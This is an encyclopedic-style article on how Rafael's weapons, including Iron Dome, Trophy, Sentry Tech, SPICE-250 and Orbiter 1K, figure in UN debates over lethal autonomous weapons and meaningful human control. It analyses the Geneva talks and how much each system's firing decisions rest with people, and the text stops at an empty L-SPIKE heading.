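# Rafael's weapons in the international debate over lethal autonomous weapons

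## Rafael, the campaign and the UN talks

Rafael Advanced Defense Systems is a state-owned Israeli arms manufacturer best known for the Iron Dome missile defence system. Several of its weapons use software to find a target, recognise it or, in some cases, fire. Governments, lawyers and campaigners therefore repeatedly cite these weapons in debates about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed LAWS at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but still disagree about which weapons the term covers.

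### The company

According to *Rafael Advanced Defense Systems*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Israeli government set up a Science Corps in 1948 to do research and design for its armed forces, and reorganised it ten years later as Rafael, within the Ministry of Defense. Rafael became a limited company in 2002, still owned by the state. *Rafael*, a hostile but detailed profile by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade, ranks it third among Israel's arms companies and puts its staff at 10,000.

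Missile defence is a large part of Rafael's business. Besides Iron Dome, it makes David's Sling, developed with the American company Raytheon, and the Spyder air defence systems. It also makes Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles against incoming missiles, and Spike guided missiles. Its sales in 2025 came to about 21.7 billion shekels, 54% of which went to the Israeli military, according to ynetnews' *Rafael posts another year of record sales at 21.7 billion shekels*. Chomsky's *Rafael reports record 2025 results with $6.8 billion in sales* gives the total as $6.8 billion. The order book has since grown to 83.1 billion shekels, after a 1.8-billion-euro sale of air defence systems to Greece, according to *83 מיליארד שקל* (Zomer, 2026), a Hebrew report on the third quarter of 2026.

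The Israeli state owns Rafael, is its largest customer and owes it 8 billion shekels in unpaid bills. The government has been considering a sale of shares but, Zomer reports, had not decided by late November 2026. One obstacle is secrecy, because a listed company has to disclose its affairs and ynetnews describes much of what Rafael would have to disclose as highly classified.

States hold the Geneva talks through the UN expert group on LAWS, which admits governments, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Companies cannot take part in their own right, so Rafael comes into the debate mainly through its products. Any definition of LAWS has to include or exclude existing weapons, and *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group,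 lists the treatment of existing defensive systems among the most controversial points. A definition broad enough to include Rafael's Iron Dome would bring a working national defence under whatever rules follow, while one that exempts everything already in service might leave very little for the rules to cover.

Liran Antebi's *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argued that the country's security threats and its place in the world arms industry gave it no incentive to support a pre-emptive ban. Israel had been the world's leading exporter of unmanned aircraft for part of the preceding decade. Antebi writes as an adviser on Israeli policy and is sympathetic to the government's position, which makes the acknowledgement of a commercial motive more credible.

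Outsiders also depend on manufacturers for much of what they know about how these weapons work, and that evidence can be misleading. Frank Slijper (2017), in *Where to draw the line*, a survey of weapons for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, complained that makers had helped to blur the distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" and had profited from the confusion. Some call a product autonomous when a person still controls its critical functions. They also advertise products that may never enter service. A brochure is therefore better evidence of what a company wants buyers to believe a weapon can do than of how an army uses it.

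Other companies make many of the Israeli weapons in this literature. Harpy and Harop, probably the most cited, come from Israel Aerospace Industries, a separate company that the state also owns, as Globes' *Israeli defense firms' orders backlog balloons to $80b* notes. Both are loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target. Harpy flies for up to nine hours and homes in on enemy radar without further orders, while Harop's maker advertises a person in control and a way to abort the attack. Azerbaijan reportedly killed seven people with a Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh. Some observers called them the first victims of a killer robot, although Antebi points out that nobody outside knew whether the weapon had been operating autonomously. Israel Aerospace Industries also makes the Green Dragon, UVision makes the Hero series, and G-NIUS made the Guardium,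 an unmanned vehicle for patrolling the Gaza border.

According to CAAT, Rafael developed Iron Dome with Israel Aerospace Industries, so both companies appear in descriptions of it. The Orbiter 1K, a loitering munition, comes from Aeronautics, which Rafael bought in 2019, so older sources correctly list it as another company's weapon.

### The campaign

Organised opposition to lethal autonomous weapons systems dates from 2012. In November of that year, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called on all states to prohibit by treaty the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". A coalition of non-governmental organisations, now named Stop Killer Robots, formed in the same year, with Human Rights Watch and PAX among its founders.

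*Losing Humanity* bases its case mostly on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from fighters, and telling a frightened civilian from a threatening one often requires reading the person's intentions, which the paper argues a robot could not do. Soldiers must also refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, a judgement the paper describes as too dependent on context to program. If a machine killed unlawfully, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would each have a plausible defence, so perhaps no one would be held accountable.

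The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already argued the opposite, and *Losing Humanity* describes his view at some length. He argued that a machine feels no fear or anger, has no need to protect itself, and can process more information than a soldier. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that would first check a proposed attack against fixed legal prohibitions, then estimate whether the harm to civilians was proportionate, and block the attack if it failed either test. He conceded that it was too early to know whether this could work. Still, part of the legal case against LAWS rests on what machines could not do in 2012, and that part weakens as they improve. PAX's main objection, which Slijper states as a matter of human dignity, is that a machine should never make life-or-death decisions, however well it might make them.

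The campaign's demand has since changed. In 2012 Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and it classed Iron Dome and Sentry Tech, a remotely operated gun on the Gaza border, as precursors. In *Killer Robots*, its current overview, Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as systems that select targets and apply force based on sensor processing rather than human input. It accepts that some have existed for years within tight limits of type, place and duration. The coalition now asks for a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions on such weapons. This is more practical than a ban on a future technology, but it makes the status of weapons already in service harder to avoid.

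### The loop and meaningful human control

People on all sides describe a person's part in an attack by reference to a "loop", the sequence of steps from finding a target to firing at it. *Losing Humanity* gave definitions that many later writers have used:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can do both by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
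- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

*Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so thin that the operator could not realistically stop an attack, even if the weapon nominally belonged to the middle category. It cited the military analyst Peter W. Singer on an American gun that shoots down rockets and shells, whose operator has about half a second to veto the computer's choice. It also pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

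A weapon with a person in the loop can have the same defect. Suppose software shows a soldier a map reference labelled "rocket launcher" every minute or so, and the soldier has five seconds to approve or reject a strike. The soldier sees no picture of the place and no explanation of how the software chose the label. By the end of the shift, the soldier has approved all two hundred strikes. Although a person ordered every attack, the same attacks would have happened if the software had approved them automatically.

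The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to deal with this. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced it, and campaigners want it made a legal standard so that people keep real control over whom or what a weapon attacks. PAX defines a killer robot as a weapon that, once activated, operates without meaningful human control over its critical functions, which include identifying and selecting a target and applying force to it. For the approvals in the example to amount to meaningful control, the soldier would need time, information about the target and a practical chance to refuse.

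People can also control a weapon by setting limits before it fires. Even if nobody approves the individual shots, a commander who allows a weapon to attack only radar transmitters, over an empty stretch of sea, for one hour may have more influence over what it hits than a soldier who has to authorize each shot. A person's place in the loop is therefore a poor guide to how much that person decides.

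The standard is imprecise. Antebi reported that by 2018 it was losing support in the UN talks, partly because the phrase, though simple enough for everyone to adopt, proved hard to apply, and partly because some governments disliked having human rights organisations lead the debate. Diplomats later used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch, the chair, illustrated the difficulty by asking whether an operator taking the device out of its box before use counts as human intervention. He answered "Probably not", then asked where exactly the line should fall.

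### How the Geneva talks work

The forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a framework convention and five protocols, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on LAWS could be a sixth protocol.

The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In den Bosch defended this arrangement, arguing that a slower agreement with everyone on board is worth more than a quick one with little support among the states that matter militarily. But it also gives the states with the most to lose from a rule a veto over its wording.

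The parties to the convention took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group's best-known contribution is a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed. It drew up the first ten as possible principles in 2018 and added the last in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and developers should assess and reduce risks while they design and test a system. The principle added in 2019 is that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law.

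These principles passed because hardly anyone could object to them. They do not define LAWS or specify how much control a person must have, and they create no new obligations. In its 2019 report, the GGE also accepted that people can exercise their responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle. Under that wording, a state could count decisions made during design and programming as an exercise of that responsibility.

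The group stalled when it tried to go further. Governments had four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, or no new measures. According to Digital Watch, the group could not even agree in 2021 on how to record its conclusions. The deadlock ended in 2023 with a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let states draft the content of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

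Drafting began in 2024, when In den Bosch wrote a "rolling text", a best guess at what everyone might accept, which he revised after each session. It had five parts: a description of LAWS, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. The draft included limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the area and duration of its operation, which a commander can impose in advance. The whole text remained provisional, and the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that no part has reached consensus until all parts have.

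Support for turning the text into a treaty or other instrument grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's monitoring team, found 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text at the end of 2025 and 76 by early September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, which is a majority of the parties, but decisions require consensus. A total of 130 states had at some point favoured a legally binding instrument in general terms. In a March 2026 Reuters interview republished by Al-Monitor (2026), in den Bosch said the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding agreement by the end of the year would realistically be missed.

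The GGE finished its own task on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report with an agreed set of elements. These include a description of LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), observes that the wording describes LAWS by what a system can do, which broadens its scope. Read literally, it seems to cover a weapon with an automatic mode even while its crew keep that mode switched off, which matters for Rafael's defensive systems. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating. That decision was left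 to the convention's review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) noted that the parties had set the conference for 16–20 November after some trouble finding a delegation willing to chair it.

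## Iron Dome, Trophy and Sentry Tech: automated defences against missiles and people

Iron Dome shoots down rockets in flight, Trophy destroys missiles just before they hit a tank, and Sentry Tech is a machine gun on the Gaza boundary that soldiers fire from a distant control room. All three find and track targets automatically. They differ in how much a person has to do before they fire and whether they fire at objects or at people. Both differences affect whether it makes sense to treat these systems as forerunners of LAWS.

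### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets and shells since April 2011. A battery has a radar, a battle management system and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by an American think tank. It can engage targets up to 70 kilometres away and defend an area of up to 150 square kilometres. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an undated trade report, describes how the computer and the operator divide the work. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

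1. The radar detects an object in flight and tracks it.
2. The battle management system projects where the object will land. It disregards rockets heading for open ground, which saves interceptors, and marks those heading for a protected area in red.
3. For each threat, the system calculates more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds. It looks for the best match of target, interceptor and launcher, and takes account of no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.
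4. It proposes a firing plan and asks the operator for permission to launch. The operator can approve the plan, choose another or override the system and assign a particular launcher.
5. The Tamir flies towards the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own radar and explodes close to it.

Only the fourth step needs a person, and sources disagree about whether it always does. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes much the same sequence and adds that the operator has to decide immediately or the interception will fail. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System*, written after the 2014 Gaza war, calls Iron Dome automated but "human-in-the-loop". An undated Israel Today article goes further, saying soldiers always make the final decision. It quotes an operator, Elisha, who described choosing "in a flash" which rockets to shoot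 down, to save interceptors for those heading towards towns.

The main dissent comes from Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They wrote that air defence systems can run with a person either in the loop, approving every launch, or on the loop, able only to abort launches. They said the choice of mode for Iron Dome and the American Patriot depends on the threat and the operational circumstances, but warned that there was too little information about the rules of engagement for a detailed comparison.

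These accounts are compatible if Israeli crews normally approve each launch but can switch to automatic fire when too many rockets arrive at once. Only Israel Today's "always" would then be wrong. But the SIPRI survey is ambiguous. Its main text describes Iron Dome as having a choice of modes, yet its appendix omits Iron Dome from a list of 19 air defence systems "with autonomous engagement". That list includes Patriot and Arrow 2, a missile defence system that Rafael helped to build. The survey is also nine years old, so the software may have changed.

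Even where crews approve every launch, they may have little control over the decision. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems including Iron Dome, argues that when a system works at machine speed, a requirement to approve each attack can in practice give operators only a brief chance to veto it. To supervise the system properly, the study argues, operators must understand the situation and know enough about how the computer selects and ranks threats to question its choices. It found that operators do not always meet both conditions. An Iron Dome operator can see a rocket's predicted landing point on a digital map but has no time to check the computer's calculation.

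If an Iron Dome operator approves a launch too readily, the result is usually a wasted interceptor. The serious risks are hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft and dropping debris on people below. Human Rights Watch noted that debris can fall on people even when an interception succeeds. But if the operator fails to approve a launch in time, a rocket may hit a town. Quick approval is therefore easier to defend for Iron Dome than for a strike on a person.

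### Trophy

Trophy is an active protection system for vehicles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, sensors in such systems detect a projectile, a computer calculates from its speed and path whether it is a threat, and if it is, the system fires at it. The countermeasure may break up the projectile, set off its warhead early or change its angle so that it is less likely to pierce the armour.

The crew have no time to approve any of this. The SIPRI survey cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The survey gives no reaction time for Trophy, but a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal. All 17 active protection systems in the survey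 therefore detect, select and engage projectiles without a person, and its appendix lists Trophy among those "with autonomous engagement".

People control Trophy mainly by deciding when to switch it on. The crew can also override it or shut it down, but is unlikely to do so in time to stop a particular shot. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. *Losing Humanity* judges autonomy by whether an operator could realistically stop an attack. By that test, an active Trophy is more clearly fully autonomous than either Iron Dome or Sentry Tech, yet it has received less attention. *Meaning-less Human Control* left out active protection systems to keep its scope narrow, but recommended further research on them.

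Trophy aims at projectiles, but people may be standing next to the vehicle. Many active protection systems use explosive rounds, and Boulanin and Verbruggen say these create a high risk of unintended casualties. They report that the American military, which pioneered the technology, had not formally fielded such a system by 2017, partly because it worried about civilians and friendly troops nearby. Israel used Trophy on its Merkava tanks in the 2014 Gaza war and lost far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. Trophy's use reportedly caused no civilian deaths or injuries.

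That record is encouraging, but it covers only one war, and Boulanin and Verbruggen add that little was known about the doctrine for using such systems or their effects on bystanders. A commander can lower the risk by keeping infantry away from the vehicle or by switching Trophy off in a crowded street, though this exposes the crew. The commander has to make that decision before a missile is launched.

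### Sentry Tech

Some early reports call Sentry Tech "See-Shoot". Human Rights Watch described it in 2012 as a set of gun posts along a 60-kilometre border. Each post had a 12.7 mm (.50 calibre) machine gun that could kill at about 1 to 1.5 kilometres, and the army was considering adding anti-armour missiles to reach several kilometres. Aviation Week's undated *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives the calibre as 7.62 mm. The two sources may describe different versions.

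Sentry Tech detects movement and alerts soldiers at a distant control centre. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, an operator then takes over, uses the post's video and audio equipment to warn the person, and decides whether to fire based on the person's reaction. In July 2007, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted a news report describing a similar procedure, in which operators press a button to fire once a target has been "verified and authorized for destruction". Schneier (2007), in *Robotic Guns*, called the weapon "philosophically no different than land mines". The comparison overlooks the fact that a soldier has to press a button to fire Sentry Tech, whereas a mine is set off by its victim.

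Other evidence suggests that the soldier might be dispensable. An Israeli division commander told Defense News that the army would "have to keep the man in the loop", but qualified this with "at least in the initial phases of deployment". Human Rights Watch reasonably took this to mean that the human role might not last. The SIPRI survey lists Sentry Tech among sentry weapons "with autonomous engagement", although according to its own text the system can reportedly only alert an operator. TRT World's *Israel's autonomous 'robo-snipers' and suicide drones raise ethical dilemma* counts it among machines with "only token human involvement", but the caption of the photograph below that passage calls it remote-controlled.

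In every account that describes an actual firing procedure, a person fires the gun. The evidence for autonomous firing consists of a table heading, a journalist's general description and a commander's hint about the future. Sentry Tech was therefore most likely a remote-controlled weapon in practice, at least until 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded it as in use. The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard*, an undated article about a patrol robot, likewise describes the gun turrets around Gaza as usually remotely operated. It remains unclear whether Rafael also built in a way for the guns to fire by themselves.

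DODAAM, a South Korean competitor of Rafael, originally designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added safeguards, including a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to shoot. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen that mode, but the gun can still work without any supervision if someone changes the setting.

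### Whether defensive systems are precursors

*Losing Humanity* presented these weapons as steps towards full autonomy but divided them into two groups. It placed Iron Dome among automatic defences such as the American Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and acknowledged that these seem less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and destroy munitions. It placed Sentry Tech among "other precursors", which could target humans and would pose a greater threat if they became autonomous. Human Rights Watch feared that supervision of existing weapons was already weak and that armies would next let machines decide when to attack.

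The history of air defence gives some reason to doubt that automated missile defences lead to automated weapons against people. Engineers invented the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries had such systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that radar and fire control had improved but that the operating principle had not changed. The computer recognises a threat mainly by its speed and trajectory, which can identify a rocket heading for a town but cannot distinguish a combatant from a civilian. Further improvements to Iron Dome would make it better at stopping rockets without bringing it much closer to making that distinction.

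The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later took a milder view. In 2020 answers about its proposed treaty, quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*, it said Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled settings, they target munitions, and a person can override them.

*Meaning-less Human Control* disputes this reassurance, arguing that decades of operating air defences have taught states to regard a very small human role as normal, without any public debate about whether it should be. On this view, Iron Dome could be a precursor even if none of its software were ever used in a weapon aimed at people. A government could cite the operator's few seconds as an accepted standard for another kind of attack. This argument seems stronger than the engineering one because it does not depend on rockets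 and people being equally easy to recognise.

The study also cites air defence systems that shot down airliners. In the best-documented case, the American warship *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its Aegis system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending warplane and decided to fire. Because the crew made the error, the case does not straightforwardly support more human control.

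Critics can also answer that the targets of automatic defences already include people. Newer versions of Phalanx can engage helicopters and small gunboats, which have people aboard. Russia's arms exporter advertises the AK-630M-2, an upgraded naval air defence gun, for use against exposed troops on shore. Neither example shows that a navy lets the gun choose people automatically. But a gun, a sensor and a fire-control computer designed to stop missiles can also be used against people, even if the software needs different ways of recognising them.

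Rafael, the maker of Iron Dome, also makes Sentry Tech, which connects automatic detection to a gun intended for use against people. The software can alert a soldier without telling a civilian from a fighter. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it cannot make that distinction, because sentry weapons recognise targets chiefly by heat and movement. If the army removed the soldier, nothing in the system would replace the soldier's judgement about who the person was and whether shooting was lawful.

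The need for speed also does not justify automating Sentry Tech's decision to fire. Iron Dome and Trophy automate so much because rockets and missiles leave seconds or less to respond. Someone approaching the fence on foot from a kilometre away takes more than ten minutes to arrive. A sniper may leave less time, but for most encounters an army would be automating the decision to save labour. As far as the evidence shows, Israel had not taken that step by 2017, a decade after it deployed the guns. The precursor argument is right about the available hardware, but it understates how long armies may choose to keep a person in charge.

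### A rule against targeting people

Current proposals distinguish weapons that target people from those that target objects. In a January 2026 statement to the UN expert group, Human Rights Watch asked states to add to the draft text a ban on autonomous weapon systems that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It complained that the prohibitions already in the draft largely restated existing humanitarian law. It also wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, whatever they target.

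The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal for the November 2026 review conference. He wanted states to ban any autonomous weapon aimed at people "by design or in practice", and any that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates from more than 120 states for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (Global Issues, 2026).

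The United States disputes the need for any new prohibition. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Iron Dome is a good example of the second point, but it intercepts rockets, so it offers little evidence on whether a machine should select people. A state could accept the American argument about defensive systems and still support the narrower ban.

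A ban on targeting people would not cover Iron Dome, because it targets munitions, and a person injured by falling debris is not a target. The ban would not cover Trophy either, although Trophy fires without approval and can hurt bystanders. A critic might cite Türk's words "in practice" to argue otherwise, but they more naturally describe a weapon that nominally targets objects and that armies regularly use to kill the people in or near them. Limits on where and when crews may activate Trophy would protect bystanders better than a rule about targets.

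Trophy can also calculate where an attacker fired from. If an army connected Trophy to a gun that automatically fired back at that location, the combined system would target a person, and the ban would apply to it even though Trophy itself had not changed.

Sentry Tech is designed to target people, but the ban covers only autonomous weapons, so it does not apply to the guns as long as a soldier decides on each shot. It would apply if the army let them fire by themselves. It might apply sooner if states defined autonomous weapons by what they can do and Sentry Tech turned out to have an automatic firing mode. An inspector would then need to examine the software, because the gun post would look the same either way.

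Boulanin and Verbruggen report that some lawyers think an automatic sentry gun could lawfully operate unsupervised where there is good reason to expect no civilians and where force would be proportionate, as in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. That argument would be hard to apply to Gaza, because one purpose of Sentry Tech is to stop people trying to cross the boundary, and some of them may be civilians. The proposed ban would rule out automatic fire at people in both places, even if a commander judged that civilians were unlikely to be there.

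## SPICE-250, Orbiter 1K and L-SPIKE: weapons that recognise their targets

Iron Dome and Trophy recognise a threat mainly by its speed and path, but a weapon searching for a parked missile launcher must identify it some other way. Rafael sells three attack weapons that can search for ground targets: the SPICE-250 bomb and the loitering munitions Orbiter 1K and L-SPIKE. Human control over each depends largely on how much a person decides before the search begins and whether anyone can stop the attack afterwards.

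### Matching a scene and recognising a target

SPICE, which Rafael first showed in 1999, is a family of gliding bombs and of kits that turn ordinary bombs into gliding ones. They steer by camera, so they still work when an enemy jams GPS. Both ynet's *מזהות את המטרה, מתקנות מסלול ופוגעות* (2026) and Hughes's *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* describe the technique, called scene matching. Before take-off, planners load pictures of the target area into the bomb's computer. As the bomb approaches, software compares them with the live picture from the camera in its nose and corrects its course towards the aim point.

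In scene matching, a person has already chosen the exact spot to hit. If a launcher drives away and a bus parks in its place, the bomb will still hit that spot, because the surrounding roads and buildings still match.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software learns the features of a type of object, such as a missile launcher, and then searches the camera's picture for anything that has them. ynet reports that the SPICE-250 version can also detect moving targets and distinguish them from other objects nearby. With ATR, the bomb might avoid the bus, because the software would find no launcher there, and it might follow a launcher that had moved. But ATR also allows a new kind of mistake, in which the software takes some other vehicle for a launcher.

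Outsiders can't easily judge how often that happens. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted in 2017 that ATR had existed since the 1970s but that its performance fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. They described machine learning in weapons as still experimental, because its behaviour was hard to predict. Two years later, Rafael announced that it had put deep learning, a form of machine learning, into a bomb. In the announcement, Rafael promised "very low collateral damage" but gave no error rate.

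### A SPICE-250 attack

The SPICE-250 is the smallest of the family. It weighs 113 kg, carries a warhead of about 75 kg and glides up to 100 km. In June 2019 Rafael said it had successfully tested ATR on the bomb, in an announcement that Valpolini (2019), in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, published. It describes an attack in four steps:

1. During the flight, the pilot selects the type of target to attack and allocates a target to each bomb.
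2. The aircraft releases the bombs towards the area. At first they steer by inertial navigation, which works out a bomb's position from its own movements.
3. Near the target area, the bombs use ATR to detect and recognise the targets.
4. Each bomb homes in on its "pre-defined target", either autonomously or with a human in the loop.

The wording of the first step doesn't make clear whether the pilot picks a specific object or only a type of target. The phrase "pre-defined target" suggests a specific object, but selecting a "target type" may mean picking only a category. If the pilot has seen a particular launcher on a screen and allocates it to a bomb, ATR only has to find that launcher again. But if the pilot enters "launcher" and a rough location, and three launchers are parked there, the software has to select which one to hit. The UN expert group's description of LAWS includes selecting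 the target, so a state could use either reading to argue about whether the SPICE-250 fits.

Gideon Weiss, a Rafael executive, made a bolder claim the next year. FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* quotes him calling the SPICE-250 "the first AI weapon" and saying it can "make out a target with no human involvement". He said it did so "by scene matching", the technique for finding a place that a person has already chosen, though he may have been using the term loosely to include ATR. Either way, the remark is weak evidence about whether the bomb chooses its own targets.

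Rafael's 2019 announcement does not mention aborting an attack. Hughes reported that the bomb had a two-way data link, and ynet explains that a crew can use the link to change the target or cancel the mission in flight. The Jerusalem Post's September 2026 article *Rafael, Lockheed accelerate SPICE 1000 integration on Israeli F‑35s* describes the SPICE-250 as a weapon for "man‑in‑the‑loop control". A navigator can steer it in real time, redirect it or crash it into a safe area.

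Those reports are good evidence that a crew can stop an attack, but they do not give the last moment at which an abort still works or explain what the bomb does if it loses the link. An enemy who jams GPS may well try to jam the link too. The ability to abort matters more here than for Iron Dome because, even at the speed of sound, a bomb would need about five minutes to cover 100 km, and in that time a launcher can move away and civilians can arrive.

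The number of bombs also affects how closely anyone can supervise them. ynet reports that the Israeli air force rushed the SPICE-250 into service in wartime and soon went from four bombs per sortie to 16, while Rafael had to triple production. One navigator could not steer 16 bombs approaching their targets together, so the crew would have to release them in small groups or let some home in autonomously. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel used the SPICE-250 against Iran in 2025 and 2026, but adds that Rafael and the military say little about its use. It is unclear, then, whether crews used ATR in those attacks, or how often they let a bomb finish the attack on its own.

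In February 2021 Rafael announced an extended-range version, the SPICE-250 ER, with a small jet engine and a range of at least 150 km. Hughes understood that figure to be conservative in *Rafael unveils SPICE 250 ER development*. The new version has the same ATR, but Rafael (2021) described the first step of an attack differently. Either the pilot or "the automated mission-planning" defines the target's type and location and the strike's characteristics, before or during the flight. Egozi largely repeats this in a 2026 trade report, *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael’s Precision Strike Reach*, but writes that "operators" enter the details, with the planning software as one of their tools.

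The two versions could mean the same thing in practice. But if planning software did fill in the targets and the bombs then homed in on them autonomously, a person might do no more than approve the plan.

### How unusual the SPICE-250 is

Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the vast majority of guided weapons used autonomy only to find, track and hit targets that people had assigned in advance. They named three exceptions: the American LRASM, the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile with its close relative the Joint Strike Missile, and the British Dual-Mode Brimstone. Only Brimstone was in service at the time.

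Brimstone's operator can delegate the choice of target to the missile. After assessing whether friendly forces or civilians might be in an area, the operator gives the missile that area to search and a type of target. The missile then uses radar to look for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. It has no mode that requires a person to approve the attack, although a crew can choose to guide it with a laser.

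The SPICE-250 moved closer to this small group with the 2019 announcement, since its software could now look for a type of object as well as a place. Its data link still gives the crew more opportunity to intervene than a Brimstone crew has. But Rafael advertises the weapon for use against "multiple target types", which is a harder recognition problem than finding armoured vehicles.

Rafael's use of the word "autonomous" does not settle the matter. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that in missile engineering the word often means only that a missile finds its assigned target by itself. Rafael applies it to the whole SPICE family, including bombs that can only match scenes.

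### Orbiter 1K

Loitering munitions allow more time between launch and attack, and an operator can launch one before anyone has found a target. Most are remotely operated. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four in service that could find, track and attack targets with complete autonomy after launch. These were Harpy, its successors Harop and Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K, made by Aeronautics, which is now part of Rafael.

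The Orbiter 1K also has a mode with a person in the loop, and Boulanin and Verbruggen thought its autonomous mode was probably reserved for attacks on air defences. In these attacks, a loitering munition flies to an area that people have set in advance, switches on a sensor that detects radar signals, and dives at a transmitter. If it has a list of priorities and cannot find the most important target, it looks for the next one. Recognising a radar by the signals it transmits is much easier than telling one vehicle from another by camera.

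The explanation fits Harpy better than the Orbiter 1K. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a study of arms companies for PAX, describes the Orbiter's warhead as a charge packed with tungsten pellets, for use against people and unarmoured vehicles. It could damage a radar, but its design suggests that the maker expected customers to attack other targets too. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the Orbiter's autonomous mode if it could send the drone after people found by camera, but not if it works only against radars.

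The supervised mode may also involve less human control than its name implies. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an operator who watches the weapon search for a predefined type of target and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. After aborting, the operator can make the weapon circle again, destroy itself or, with some models, fly home. Because the operator can abort an attack but does not have to order it, they are "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

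The best-known controversy over the Orbiter 1K concerned its seller, Aeronautics. Slijper recounts that in 2017 Israel's defence ministry blocked a sale to Azerbaijan after reports that the company had demonstrated the drone there against Armenian targets. Aeronautics denied the reports. If they were true, people decided to attack an enemy during a sales demonstration, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented the attack.

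### L-SPIKE

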